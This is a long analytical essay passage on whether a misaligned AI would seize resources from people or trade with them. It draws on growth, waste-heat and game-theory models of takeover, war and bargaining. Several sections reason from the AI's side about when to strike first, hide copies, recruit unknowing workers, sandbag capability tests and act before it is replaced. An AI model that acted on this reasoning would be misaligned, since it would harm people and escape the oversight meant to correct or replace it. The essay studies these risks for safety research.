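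Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast the economy could produce new supplies once AI and robots can do all human work. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds the machinery each industry needs and calculates how fast the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. With the production methods of 2017, output would double in about a year, or in well under two years if construction time is included. If the economy reinvested half its output and people consumed the rest, doubling would take 20 months.

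Energy is the tightest limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, part of Binder's fuller analysis, explains this by how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day needs ten days to produce enough energy for another panel, which limits how fast an economy running on such panels could grow. With today's solar technology, the power industry would need about 1.6 years to produce the energy used to make everything that goes into it, and the whole economy would double about every 17 months. Very light panels, designed to last one year instead of 25, could in principle let the power supply double in two or three weeks. That is a limit for energy alone, and robots and chips have longer supply chains that might be slower.

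Growth would also be slower at first. Today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them, so Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years and the second another two. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper, so people could be competing with automated industry for inputs well before they benefited much from the goods it produced. Raising everyone to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

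Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder has shown such growth is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That is fair, since the calculation assumes full automation and a willingness to reinvest. Readers of Part 1 also disagreed about whether chip-making would limit growth. Binder replied that it is too small a share of the economy's capital to hold the rest back. One reader doubted that money alone could rapidly expand an industry so complex and with such long lead times, and another suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up. If the doubters are right, the gap between taking a resource and substituting for it is widest for chips, which an AI is likely to want first.

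Minerals seem less of an obstacle. Building an economy four times larger would largely exhaust the world's oil, but solar and nuclear power could replace it. Making enough of Binder's lightweight solar panels to generate about 100 terawatts, five or six times the power people use now, would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium. However, seawater contains more iodine, and other panel designs need no caesium.

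They would also cover about 2.5 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Argentina. Covering all the land on Earth would yield about 6,000 terawatts. A commenter on Part 1 compares the process to building automated factories on an alien planet whose "native critters" sometimes sit on something the factories need. The builder can trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them, and output grows in every case.

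### The heat limit

To find out how much waste heat would warm Earth, Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, balance the energy that the planet receives against the energy it radiates, which rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If waste heat adds a fraction *x* to the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the average surface temperature *T* rises by

Δ*T* = *T* × [(1 + *x*)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

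With *T* at 288 kelvin (15 °C) and *x* at 1 per cent, this gives the 0.7 °C mentioned earlier. That 1 per cent is about 2.4 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Present energy use is just under 0.04 watts per square metre and would reach that level after six doublings. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere already trap slightly more heat, 2.7 watts per square metre.

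The formula probably underestimates warming because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Balbi and Lingam applied it to a forecast for the United States and western Europe in 2100 and got 0.36 °C, while a climate simulation had given 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

The table shows when waste heat would cause three levels of warming if all energy use grew steadily from the start of 2027.

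| Energy use doubles every | 0.7 °C (65 times present use) | 7 °C (650 times) | Boiling point of water (11,800 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2208 | 2308 | 2434 |
| 4.6 years | 2054 | 2070 | 2089 |
| 2 years | 2039 | 2045 | 2054 |
| 1 year | 2033 | 2036 | 2040 |

The first row continues the past century's growth of about 2.3 per cent a year. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy uses that rate to show that growth in energy use has to stop, and he expects it to stop long before the oceans boil. The last two rows roughly match Binder's automated economies. Those could not start in 2027 because the robots don't exist, so the length of time in these rows matters more than the date.

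The 4.6-year row uses the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand given in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), which calculates that Earth would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years at that rate. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), an essay on their work, points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people well before then. But the 67-year figure, like the dates in the table, assumes that all human energy use grows as fast as AI's. Data centres alone would have to grow about 22,000-fold to cause the first 0.7 °C of warming, which would take until about 2090 at their 2025 growth rate.

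Solar power is a partial exception, since the sunlight would have reached Earth anyway. Panels add heat only when they are darker than what they cover, because they then absorb light that would have been reflected back into space. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, panels that reflect 10 per cent of the light, on a planet that reflects 30 per cent, add about 0.22 watts of heat for each watt they absorb. If they turn a quarter of what they absorb into electricity, they add nearly 0.9 watts of heat per watt of electricity. This is only slightly less than the 1 watt of heat released by using a watt of nuclear electricity, not counting the plant's waste heat. More efficient panels, or panels on darker ground, would add less heat per watt of electricity.

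People would suffer from the heat long before it forced an AI to move its machines into space. Seven degrees of warming would devastate farming, whereas a data centre could keep running with larger coolers. If energy use doubled every year, warming would go from 0.7 degrees to seven in about three years, which would leave people little time to notice the problem and stop it.

### Mercury in 31 years

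The best-known estimate of how fast automated industry could spread into space comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Armstrong and Sandberg think travel between galaxies is easy, and they ask why no aliens have reached us from another galaxy. Launching probes at every galaxy within reach would first require a Dyson swarm, which they propose building from the planet Mercury.

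The proposed swarm consists of lightweight mirrors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, which focus sunlight on heat engines and solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere with that radius, would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre. As solid iron, that would be half a millimetre thick, which is more than a mirror needs.

Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of their energy launches material into space, and the rest is used to process the material or is wasted. Turning the material into working collectors takes five years. The collectors then beam power back to Mercury to launch more material, with an overall efficiency of one third. On these figures, the first panels would launch enough material in five years for about 670 square kilometres of mirrors. Repeating the cycle would dismantle Mercury completely in 31 years and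 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Earth's sunlight would hardly change for about 27 years and then mostly disappear, unless the builders left a gap for it.

Armstrong and Sandberg count the 31 years from when the panels are already on Mercury, with every step fully automatic. They wanted to find out what known physics allows, and assumed only that people would plausibly have AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia.

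Heat is also a serious difficulty. They mention worries about cooling the planet's core, but a rough calculation suggests that the problem extends well beyond the core. Pulling Mercury apart takes at least 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, about 80 minutes of the Sun's entire output. Suppose the launchers wasted only a tenth as much energy as they put into the material, and most of that heat came out over four years. To radiate it away, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 4,000 °C, which is above the boiling point of iron. The builders would need radiators far larger than the planet, or much more time.

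So the estimate is more useful for illustrating exponential growth than for predicting a schedule. Starting with a thousand square kilometres of panels instead of one would save only slightly more than one five-year cycle. The length of each cycle matters far more than the amount of starting equipment, which affects how much an AI would gain by seizing equipment from people.

### Needing people in the meantime

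Neyer's argument that an AI might protect the people who keep it running is strongest before the AI has its own industry. An AI that cut off a region's water might lose the technicians who lived there, and one that provoked a war might lose the chip factories for good.

This dependence could last for years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace, they would make 16 million a year by 2030. Epoch warns that the trend starts from a tiny and unusual base. Production of robotic arms, a much older industry, was doubling only every eight years. These figures assume that people still run the factories, but AI managers would also have to start with existing machines.

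An AI could need people's work without needing their consent. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that hires people for small, separate tasks that don't seem suspicious, until it has its own supply chains and factories. The workers could stop the project by refusing to work, but only if they knew what they were working on. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine the AI hiding copies of itself, for example in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. That would help it survive, but a trailer can't make chips. Larger projects are also harder to hide, because somebody would notice something like a new power station.

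An AI in the "can take, no substitute" row depends on people, so it has a strong reason not to take what its suppliers need to keep working, or at least to keep them from finding out who took it.

### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

How much an AI loses by waiting depends first on its patience. A patient AI loses almost nothing by waiting thirty years for a swarm, but one that values each year's results 10 per cent less than the previous year's would lose about 96 per cent of the value.

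The AI's gain from taking people's resources early is easier to calculate. Suppose seizing the world's factories and power stations made its own industry ten times larger. If that industry doubles every year, the seizure saves it 3.3 years. For a patient AI without rivals, that is hardly worth any risk. But if a rival AI is growing at the same rate, a 3.3-year lead means having ten times as many factories as the rival for as long as both keep growing. Binder makes the same point about countries, noting that a two-year head start means four times the production in an economy that doubles yearly.

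An AI may also expect its makers to replace it. Let *p* be its chance of success if it acts now, and *P* its chance if it first waits *t* years to become stronger. In each of those years it runs a risk *h* that somebody replaces it or a rival overtakes it. If it counts any such failure as a total loss, it prefers to wait when

*P* × (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup> > *p*

Suppose acting now would succeed 60 per cent of the time, and acting in five years 99 per cent. The AI then waits if the yearly risk is below about 9.5 per cent. If it also values each year 5 per cent less than the last, it waits only if the risk is below about 4.8 per cent. AI companies replace their models often, so for a system that sees replacement as a total loss, *h* could be much higher than either figure. (States have gone to war for a similar reason, when they expected to be weaker later.)

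Even a poor chance can be worth taking for an AI in that position, so an early system could be dangerous without being powerful. The AI would make an immediate attempt with only a 5 per cent chance of success if its yearly risk of being replaced were above 45 per cent. People would stop 19 in 20 such attempts, though perhaps only after the AI had done some damage.

The formula leaves out the option of never trying. An AI whose goal is to double a data centre's capacity can usually get most of what it wants by doing its job, and then neither gamble is worth taking. Being replaced also matters less to an AI that expects its successor to finish the same work. So an AI has the most reason to hurry if it wants things its makers would never give it and expects a successor that doesn't want them.

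Uncertainty mostly gives an AI reason to wait. If it isn't sure whether it could keep what it seized, or how well the power grid would run without its operators, it can learn more before acting. It could still seize the farms next year, whereas people might switch it off after a failed attempt. But it may also be unsure how long it will have the chance, and a rumour of a stronger rival could be reason enough to act before learning more.

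What an AI does while it waits matters to people as much as how long it waits. If it improves cooling loops and solar panels, it will need less of the farmers' water, whereas building robots and hidden supply chains would make it better able to take the water and remove its main reason for restraint. People may find it hard to tell which is happening, because a factory that makes robots to build solar panels can also make robots to guard a well.

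## Would an AI gain more by trading with people than by taking?

An AI that depends on people's work has a reason to pay them for it. Some writers argue that this reason would remain even if the AI could do every job better than any person, because it would still gain by leaving some jobs to people and buying what they produced.

### Hot dogs and buns

The argument for trade starts from *comparative advantage*, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries. In Freedonia, 10 hot dogs take 6 hours of labour and 15 buns take 4. In Sylvania, either batch takes 10 hours. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they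 trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, each country still ends up with 30 of both, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Sylvania is slower at making both hot dogs and buns, but it gives up fewer buns to make a hot dog. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Both gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, and here they trade at 2.

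An AI could be in Freedonia's position. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests that a superintelligence might leave zinc production to people because it had better uses for its processing power, such as interstellar engineering. So people could still be useful to an AI that is better than them at everything.

But Ricardo's arithmetic compares trade with no trade, and a strong AI could also take people's resources. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If seizing Sylvania's pastures would save it three, after subtracting the hours spent on the war, Freedonia gains more by seizing them. The example assumes that both countries survive and keep their land.

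Yudkowsky makes this point with the European settlement of America. The settlers could have gained from trade with Native Americans, but Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land. He applies the same reasoning to Earth's share of the Sun's output, which the $77 stood for. To buy that sunlight back, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with it, and he thinks it would be odd if they could. He compares this to trying to sell Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault would get $77 worth of enjoyment from the cookie, he can buy one for less elsewhere.

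An AI that can copy itself also has less need to save its time for the most important work, because it can build another computer and another mining robot to do the rest. It still has to choose how to use each additional kilowatt. People use about 2,250 watts each, counting everything from heating to hospitals. If a robot could do a person's job on 500 watts, the AI would forgo 1,750 watts for as long as it bought that person's work instead of taking the energy that person uses.

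### The horse analogy

Soares used the collapse in horse numbers after cars arrived as a warning, and Yudkowsky uses horses to counter the argument from comparative advantage. A horse presumably still had a comparative advantage over a lorry in some job. But if the horse's work was worth $3 a day and its hay cost $5, the owner was better off selling it to the glue factory and growing wheat in the hayfield.

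Unlike the horses that lorries replaced, people can own land and shares, bargain for a share of what is produced, and learn new jobs. They could live on income from their property even if their wages no longer covered their food. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also expect people to stay useful for much longer than many assume. At first, people might still be better than AIs at some valuable tasks. Later, AI labour might become so valuable that AIs would hand the less valuable tasks to people.

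Learning a new job helps people only until AIs learn it too. Owning property gives them a more lasting advantage, but only while others respect their ownership. An AI that respected the farmers' title to their land would have to rent or buy it, but one that ignored their title and couldn't be stopped would be in much the same position as the horse's owner. Many Native Americans lost their land even though they could bargain and learn new trades.

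### Is cooperation an instrumental goal?

The AI researchers J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser have argued that cooperation is instrumentally useful. If they are right, it is an instrumental goal like acquiring resources. An agent that others trust can specialise, borrow what it lacks and spend less on security, which helps with almost any final goal.

Cooperation does seem to be an instrumental goal, but an agent pursues it only while it helps, and how much it helps depends on the partner. An AI could cooperate closely with other AIs and still take all the water from a valley where people live. The best reply is that robbing the weak would hurt an AI's reputation, because it would show every other party what to expect if the AI ever became stronger than them. This might restrain an AI that expects to meet its equals. However, the European states that took land in America went on trading with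 one another, so a bad record with weak parties didn't prevent cooperation among strong ones.

### Four games about zinc

Thompson, an economist, asks when purely selfish reasons would stop a misaligned superintelligence from taking people's resources. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. He analyses four games in which people have progressively less protection.

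| What protects people | The AI's outcomes, best first | People's outcomes, best first | The AI holds back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Steals unpunished; trades; steals and is punished | Trade; then punishing or accepting the theft, whichever costs less | Punishing costs people less than the theft |
| Rival AIs | Steals; skims; takes what is left after people flee; trades | Trade; losing a little; fleeing; staying and losing everything | It is patient enough |
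| The AI's lasting stake | Steals; taxes; takes what robbed people still make; trades | Trade; paying tax; losing everything | It is patient enough |
| Trade on credit | Steals a surplus; trades; ignores people; steals from people who have little | Trade; keeping a surplus; living without one; losing a little; losing a surplus | Zinc later is worth more to it than ignoring people now |

In the first game, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it, and people then decide whether to punish it. They might fine it, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access. Suppose people lose 8 from a theft and would lose 5 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI. They will punish it, so an AI that foresees this buys the zinc. If they lose only 3 from the theft, they let it go, and the AI steals. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost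 too much. In the valley, an AI that took a little water from each of a thousand wells might never do enough damage at any one of them to justify a lawsuit. People could do better by punishing small thefts at a loss to discourage later ones, but the game is played only once.

In the second game, no government is strong enough to punish an AI. Several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and the game repeats forever. The local AI can steal everything or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's territory. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete by taking less. This works only if the rival really does take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc, and if people can move what the AI wants, which is possible with an engineer's labor but not with the aquifer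 under a farm.

### How patient does the AI have to be?

In the third game, one AI has no rivals and people have no moves. Thompson borrows the reasoning for this game from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. A ruler who expects to stay in power has an "encompassing interest" in what the subjects produce, because people who lose everything this year will produce less next year. The AI may therefore prefer to tax people, taking part of their output in every period and leaving them enough to keep working.

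Let *S* be what the AI gets in the period when it steals, *s* what it gets in each later period, and *T* what it gets per period by taxing. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the AI gives to a payoff one period later. At 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period counts as 9 now. Taxing forever is then worth *T* / (1 − δ), and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ). The AI taxes if

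δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

Suppose stealing yields 10 in the first period and 2 in each later period, while taxing yields 6 every period. The threshold is 4/8, so the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 0.5. The table shows how the threshold changes if stealing leaves the AI with more in later periods.

| Yield per period after stealing | The AI taxes if δ is at least | Value of stealing at δ = 0.9 (taxing is worth 60) |
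|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 28 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 55 |
| 6 | No value is high enough | 64 |
| 8 | No value is high enough | 82 |

When the later yield is 6, the AI gets as much in each later period as it would from taxing, plus an extra 4 in the first. When the later yield is above 6, patience makes stealing more attractive, because a patient AI gives more weight to the larger later income.

In Thompson's game, the later yield is whatever robbed people still produce. An AI with robots and solar panels could get a higher yield by working the land itself. If its machines got 5 a period from a farm that had paid 6 in tax, the AI would leave the farmer there only if its discount factor were at least 0.8. If they got 6, it would remove the farmer however patient it was.

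Machines also improve, so the AI might tax the farm at first and seize it later. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would seize the land once its own machines could get more than about 5.6 a period from it. The farmers might have years of moderate taxes, and even some help with the harvest, before they lost everything, without any change in the AI's values. If the AI's help made them productive enough to pay 8 in tax, it would wait until its machines could get about 7.8. Thompson keeps all the payoffs fixed, so his AI never switches from taxing to seizing.

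He expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because a digital system can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. But the risk of replacement, which can make an AI hurry, also lowers its discount factor. If it would otherwise value next year's results at 0.99 times this year's, a 50 per cent yearly risk of replacement lowers that to 0.495, just below the lowest threshold in the table. An AI without rivals faces less of this risk, so the problem is more serious in the second game, where the patience condition has the same form.

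Thompson also warns that giving AIs short-term preferences, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could backfire by making a powerful AI steal rather than tax. The argument holds once the AI has the power to do either, but short-term preferences also make it less likely to seek that power.

Even successful restraint leaves people badly off in this game. He calls the tax a kind of theft because people get nothing in return, and it fits the definition of a resource conflict. He also considers an AI that enslaves people, and argues that a patient one would give them food, healthcare and education if that raised their output. By this reasoning, the AI would have no motive to feed anyone too old or too ill to work.

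### Paying before the zinc exists

Thompson's last game is based on the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The AI meets people only once, so it has no stake in their future. People move first and produce either a surplus or just enough to live on. The AI steals any surplus. If there is none, stealing is hardly worth the trouble, and the AI either ignores people or pays them in advance for zinc they will make later.

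Let *E* be the value to the AI of the zinc it buys, *I* what it gets by ignoring people and looking elsewhere, and β the weight it gives to the later part of the game. It pays in advance if

β ≥ *I* / *E*.

If buying is worth 8 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, β has to be at least 0.75 for buying to be as good as ignoring them. If the AI can do just as well elsewhere, buying is never the better choice.

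In this game, people are protected because the AI can't steal what they haven't made yet. That could protect people whose skills the AI needs, but not people whose land it wants, because the land exists whether they work or not. People also need to act together in refusing to produce a surplus without payment, since anyone who does produce one gives the AI something to steal. And the game leaves out the possibility that the AI takes back its payment after the zinc arrives, which a much stronger AI might well do.

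Thompson concludes that an AI will take everything only if people can't punish it, they can't leave, and it is impatient. But the farm example shows that a patient AI will also take everything if it can get more from people's resources than people can offer it to leave them alone.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, and suggests that they could pay it to stop. In the valley, the closed loop costs the AI $15 million more than taking the farms' water. If the water is worth $20 million to the farmers, they could pay the difference and still be $5 million better off than if they lost it. Thompson adds that greater harm gives people more incentive to find a way to pay. But it doesn't give them more money, and an AI that could take the water might also take the $15 million.

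*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a market mechanism that weighs what each agent would gain from an action against what the others would lose. As a paperclip maker used up more of the environment, the other agents' combined losses would grow until they exceeded its gain from making more paperclips, and the mechanism would halt production. The argument assumes that the agents are on a "more-or-less level playing field". An AI that could ignore the mechanism and keep its factories running would not need to take part.

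### An AI that can't control its own agents

Thompson assumes that his AI is strong enough to control any agent it creates. In an earlier paper, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2017) argues that an AI might hold back because it lacks that control.

He starts with an economy that works like a jungle, where everyone is ranked by strength and the stronger can take everything from the weaker without spending anything. A paperclip AI begins at the bottom and can spend resources to become stronger. It keeps climbing as long as the next person up holds more resources than the AI must spend to overtake them. If that is true at every rank, the AI ends up with everything.

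Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building specialist AIs with goals of their own, and that it needs a specialist in gaining power to gain power. Such a specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and would use every resource to become stronger still. The paperclip AI would have the same problem with its creation as people have with AI. It would expect no paperclips if it switched the specialist on and at least some if it didn't, so it would leave the specialist off. It could still build research AIs, because they would have no power to take its resources. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would remain weak and get everything it used through voluntary trade.

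*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, somewhat supports the premise that AIs would find delegation hard. An AI that builds a more intelligent successor has to make sure the successor stays helpful, and researchers don't yet have a clear account of what that would mean.

But the AI may not need a successor with a different goal, because it might improve its own abilities while keeping its goal, or run more copies of itself. Gans acknowledges that his result fails if one AI can do the whole job without losing its original goal, and says he can't settle in the paper whether one could. He also considers a specialist whose goal is to gather resources and hand them over, but argues that it could never be certain its work was finished, so it might keep accumulating power with resources that the paperclip AI wanted.

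His conclusion also depends on it being certain that the specialist would take everything. Suppose the paperclip AI can make a million paperclips alone, a billion with an obedient specialist and none with a disobedient one. If it values every paperclip equally, it builds the specialist whenever the chance of obedience is above one in a thousand. Mistrust is therefore a much stronger restraint on a cautious AI than on one that accepts any gamble that is favourable on average.

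Many resource conflicts don't require a power-seeking specialist. The AI in the valley needs only a drill and a contractor to pump the aquifer. Gans says people can't be made worse off if the AI only trades, but even if the AI buys its wells in a voluntary sale, pumping them lowers the water under the neighbour's land.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein think law could make trade more attractive than force. An AI is now its owner's property, and a company that finds its AI misaligned will want to shut it down or retrain it, with the courts and police on its side. A misaligned AI that is able to resist therefore has a reason to attack first, and people who realise this have a reason to do the same. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

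| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

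They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People could, for example, give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Without courts, each side would gain by taking what the other offers and giving nothing back, so neither makes the deal. If the cheated side can sue for damages, cheating is no longer worthwhile. This wouldn't work for a contract not to attack each other, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. Ordinary trades are small enough for a court to enforce, and together they make peace more valuable.

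How much trade this requires depends on the gain from attacking. In the table, an AI that attacks peaceful people gains 2,000. Suppose peace also brings it 300 a year from trade, and it values each year's income 10 per cent less than the previous year's. The trade is then worth 3,000 in total, so the AI does better by keeping the peace. If the trade brings only 100 a year, it is worth 1,000, and the AI still attacks. Trade also does little to restrain a side that expects to be attacked, because on these figures that side gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back.

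Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler reforms. Threatening a misaligned AI with penalties would hardly deter it, since it already expects its owner to shut it down. A right not to be shut down would benefit the AI only by making people worse off, so the AI would expect people to withdraw the right as soon as they could. Trade would give both sides a reason to keep the arrangement.

The proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk in an open conflict. An AI that could easily overpower humanity might neither need people nor fear them. For AIs of moderate power, the gain from trade has to keep up with the gain from taking. As an AI learns to run farms and factories without people, the 5,000 in the table rises, and its income from trade may fall.

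### Companies run by AIs

A court can't take an AI's money or computing power unless it knows which AI to punish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that dozens of copies and helper programs may work on one task and then disappear. They propose the algorithmic corporation, or *A-corp*, a company that people own and AIs run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name and could act only by presenting a secure digital certificate.

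The AIs in charge would have a strong incentive to share that certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, because any other AI might waste the company's resources or get it sued. A-corps that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. A public registry could also show what each AI was allowed to do, such as signing contracts worth up to $10,000. If an A-corp drained the valley's aquifer, the farmers could sue it, and a court could award them the money it used to pay for its computers. Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require registration for AIs that act in public, because accident victims can't choose which AI harms them.

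The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make crime easier to trace, because each one would have a known human owner. To keep A-corps from moving to countries with lax rules, they propose controlling access to American markets and computing power.

A harder objection is that an AI might behave well only until its A-corp had made it rich enough to stop doing so. Arbel and colleagues answer that a misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways, whereas courts can monitor and confiscate an A-corp's assets. They also expect other A-corps to defend a legal order from which they profit. These answers are convincing while the courts are stronger than the AI. Once the AI is stronger, people again face the games where sanctions don't work,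 and the AI has more resources than it would have had without the A-corp.

Human ownership also weakens the AI's incentive to obey the law. If the AI's goal differs from the owner's, the owner can take out the profits and close the company, so the AI has less to lose than if it owned the property itself. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might pay its AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals.

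A-corps might also come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation have to go to someone, perhaps a few AI companies, and that voters could tax A-corps and distribute the money. Taxing A-corps would require people to keep political control over entities much richer than themselves. Gans, by contrast, thinks control of resources is the key to limiting the harm AIs can do, and says his results are perhaps consistent with proposals to bar AIs from owning any.

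Property rights would protect the farmers from theft, but an A-corp could still outbid them for water. Farm workers who owned no wells would have no claim against the A-corp.

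## If AIs and people want the same resources, would they bargain or fight?

A court can protect the farmers only while somebody can enforce its judgments. If nobody can, the AI and the people who want the same water have to settle the matter themselves, by agreement or by force. Countries are often in this position, and political scientists have a standard model of it. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) showed that, because war destroys things the two sides could have shared, rational states will under very broad conditions have some settlement available that both prefer to a risky and costly fight.

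In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and are about as powerful as people. He counts any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict as war, so the AIs wouldn't need a government to wage one and could fight as scattered systems, like guerrillas. Goldstein, who also co-wrote the proposal to give AIs property rights, thinks peace would be harder to reach with AIs than it usually is between states.

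### Splitting a pot of 100

Suppose an AI and people dispute resources worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each of them, and any split that gives people between 40 and 60 is better for both sides than war. (At exactly 40 or 60, one side is indifferent.)

Goldstein writes *p* for one side's chance of winning and *d* for the fraction of the pot that war destroys. That side's share can then lie anywhere from

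*p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*),

which gives 0.4 to 0.6 when *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2. (His paper prints the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), apparently a slip, since that would also be 0.4.)

A peaceful settlement can still leave people with less than they had. Suppose they hold 90 of the 100 when the dispute begins. The AI has 10 and could expect 40 from fighting, so people would have to hand over at least 30, a third of their share, to keep the peace. Mohseni (2026) makes the general point in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which can be less than it had before the two sides met.

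### Disagreement about who would win

If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, and no split of 100 gives both 60. In this example, no settlement is acceptable to both sides once their estimates add up to more than 120 per cent.

Goldstein thinks people and AIs are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning one. There has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, much of the fighting might be digital, and biological weapons would not harm computers. He accepts that the two sides might still agree, since both could be equally unsure and settle on even odds. But they may analyse the same evidence differently, and each has a reason to bluff.

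He also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile. People who were certain of victory would expect 90 from a war, so they would offer the AI at most 10. The AI would accept only if it put its own chance of winning at 20 per cent or less.

Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, war games, research into how AI systems work inside, and AIs that analyse data much as people do. Tests will help only if the AI tries its best. An AI has a reason to do badly if it expects people to shut it down once they see how capable it is.

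### Promises that the AI could later break

Two sides that agree exactly about the odds can still end up at war if the odds are about to change.

In a two-period version of the example, the resources are worth 100 in the first period and 300 in the second, which lasts longer. A war in the first period decides who gets the resources in both, so the winner gets 400. If people have an even chance of winning and war costs them 10, they expect 190 from fighting now.

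Suppose the two sides make peace instead, and the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent by the second period. War would then be worth 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 to the AI, so it would leave people at most 40. Even if the AI gave them everything in the first period, people would end up with at most 140, which is less than they could expect from fighting now.

An even split of the 400 would give each side 200, which is more than the 190 each expects from war. But even if the AI gave people all 100 available now, it would have to give them at least 90 later to match what they expect from war. By then it could limit them to 40, so people have no reason to believe a promise of 90.

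| AI's chance of winning in the second period | Most that people can get then (of 300) | Least they must get now (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 | 30 |
| 60% | 130 | 60 |
| 70% | 100 | 90 |
| 90% | 40 | 150, which is impossible |

On these figures, no settlement can hold if people expect the AI's chance to rise above about 73 per cent. The AI can work this out too, and may strike first because it expects an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the same problem.

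Goldstein gives reasons to expect a large shift: AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. States have fought over smaller shifts. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. Gradual shifts are easier to bargain over, because the rising side can compensate the other side for each small loss as it happens. Goldstein therefore suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AIs from improving AIs. In the example, this would mean keeping the AI below 73 per cent.

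Another remedy is to make promises harder to break. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) considers giving AI agents a way to bind themselves to cooperate. But others may believe such a commitment only if no human can undo it, which would require people to give up some control. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar problem for the United States, which might one day have to persuade its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI against them. The paper concludes that this would be hard if the rivals were sure of the worst, and easier if they were uncertain. Uncertainty also helps in the example. If people think the AI is as likely to stay at even odds as to reach 90 per cent, they expect up to 100 from the second period, and giving them 90 now is just enough to prevent war.

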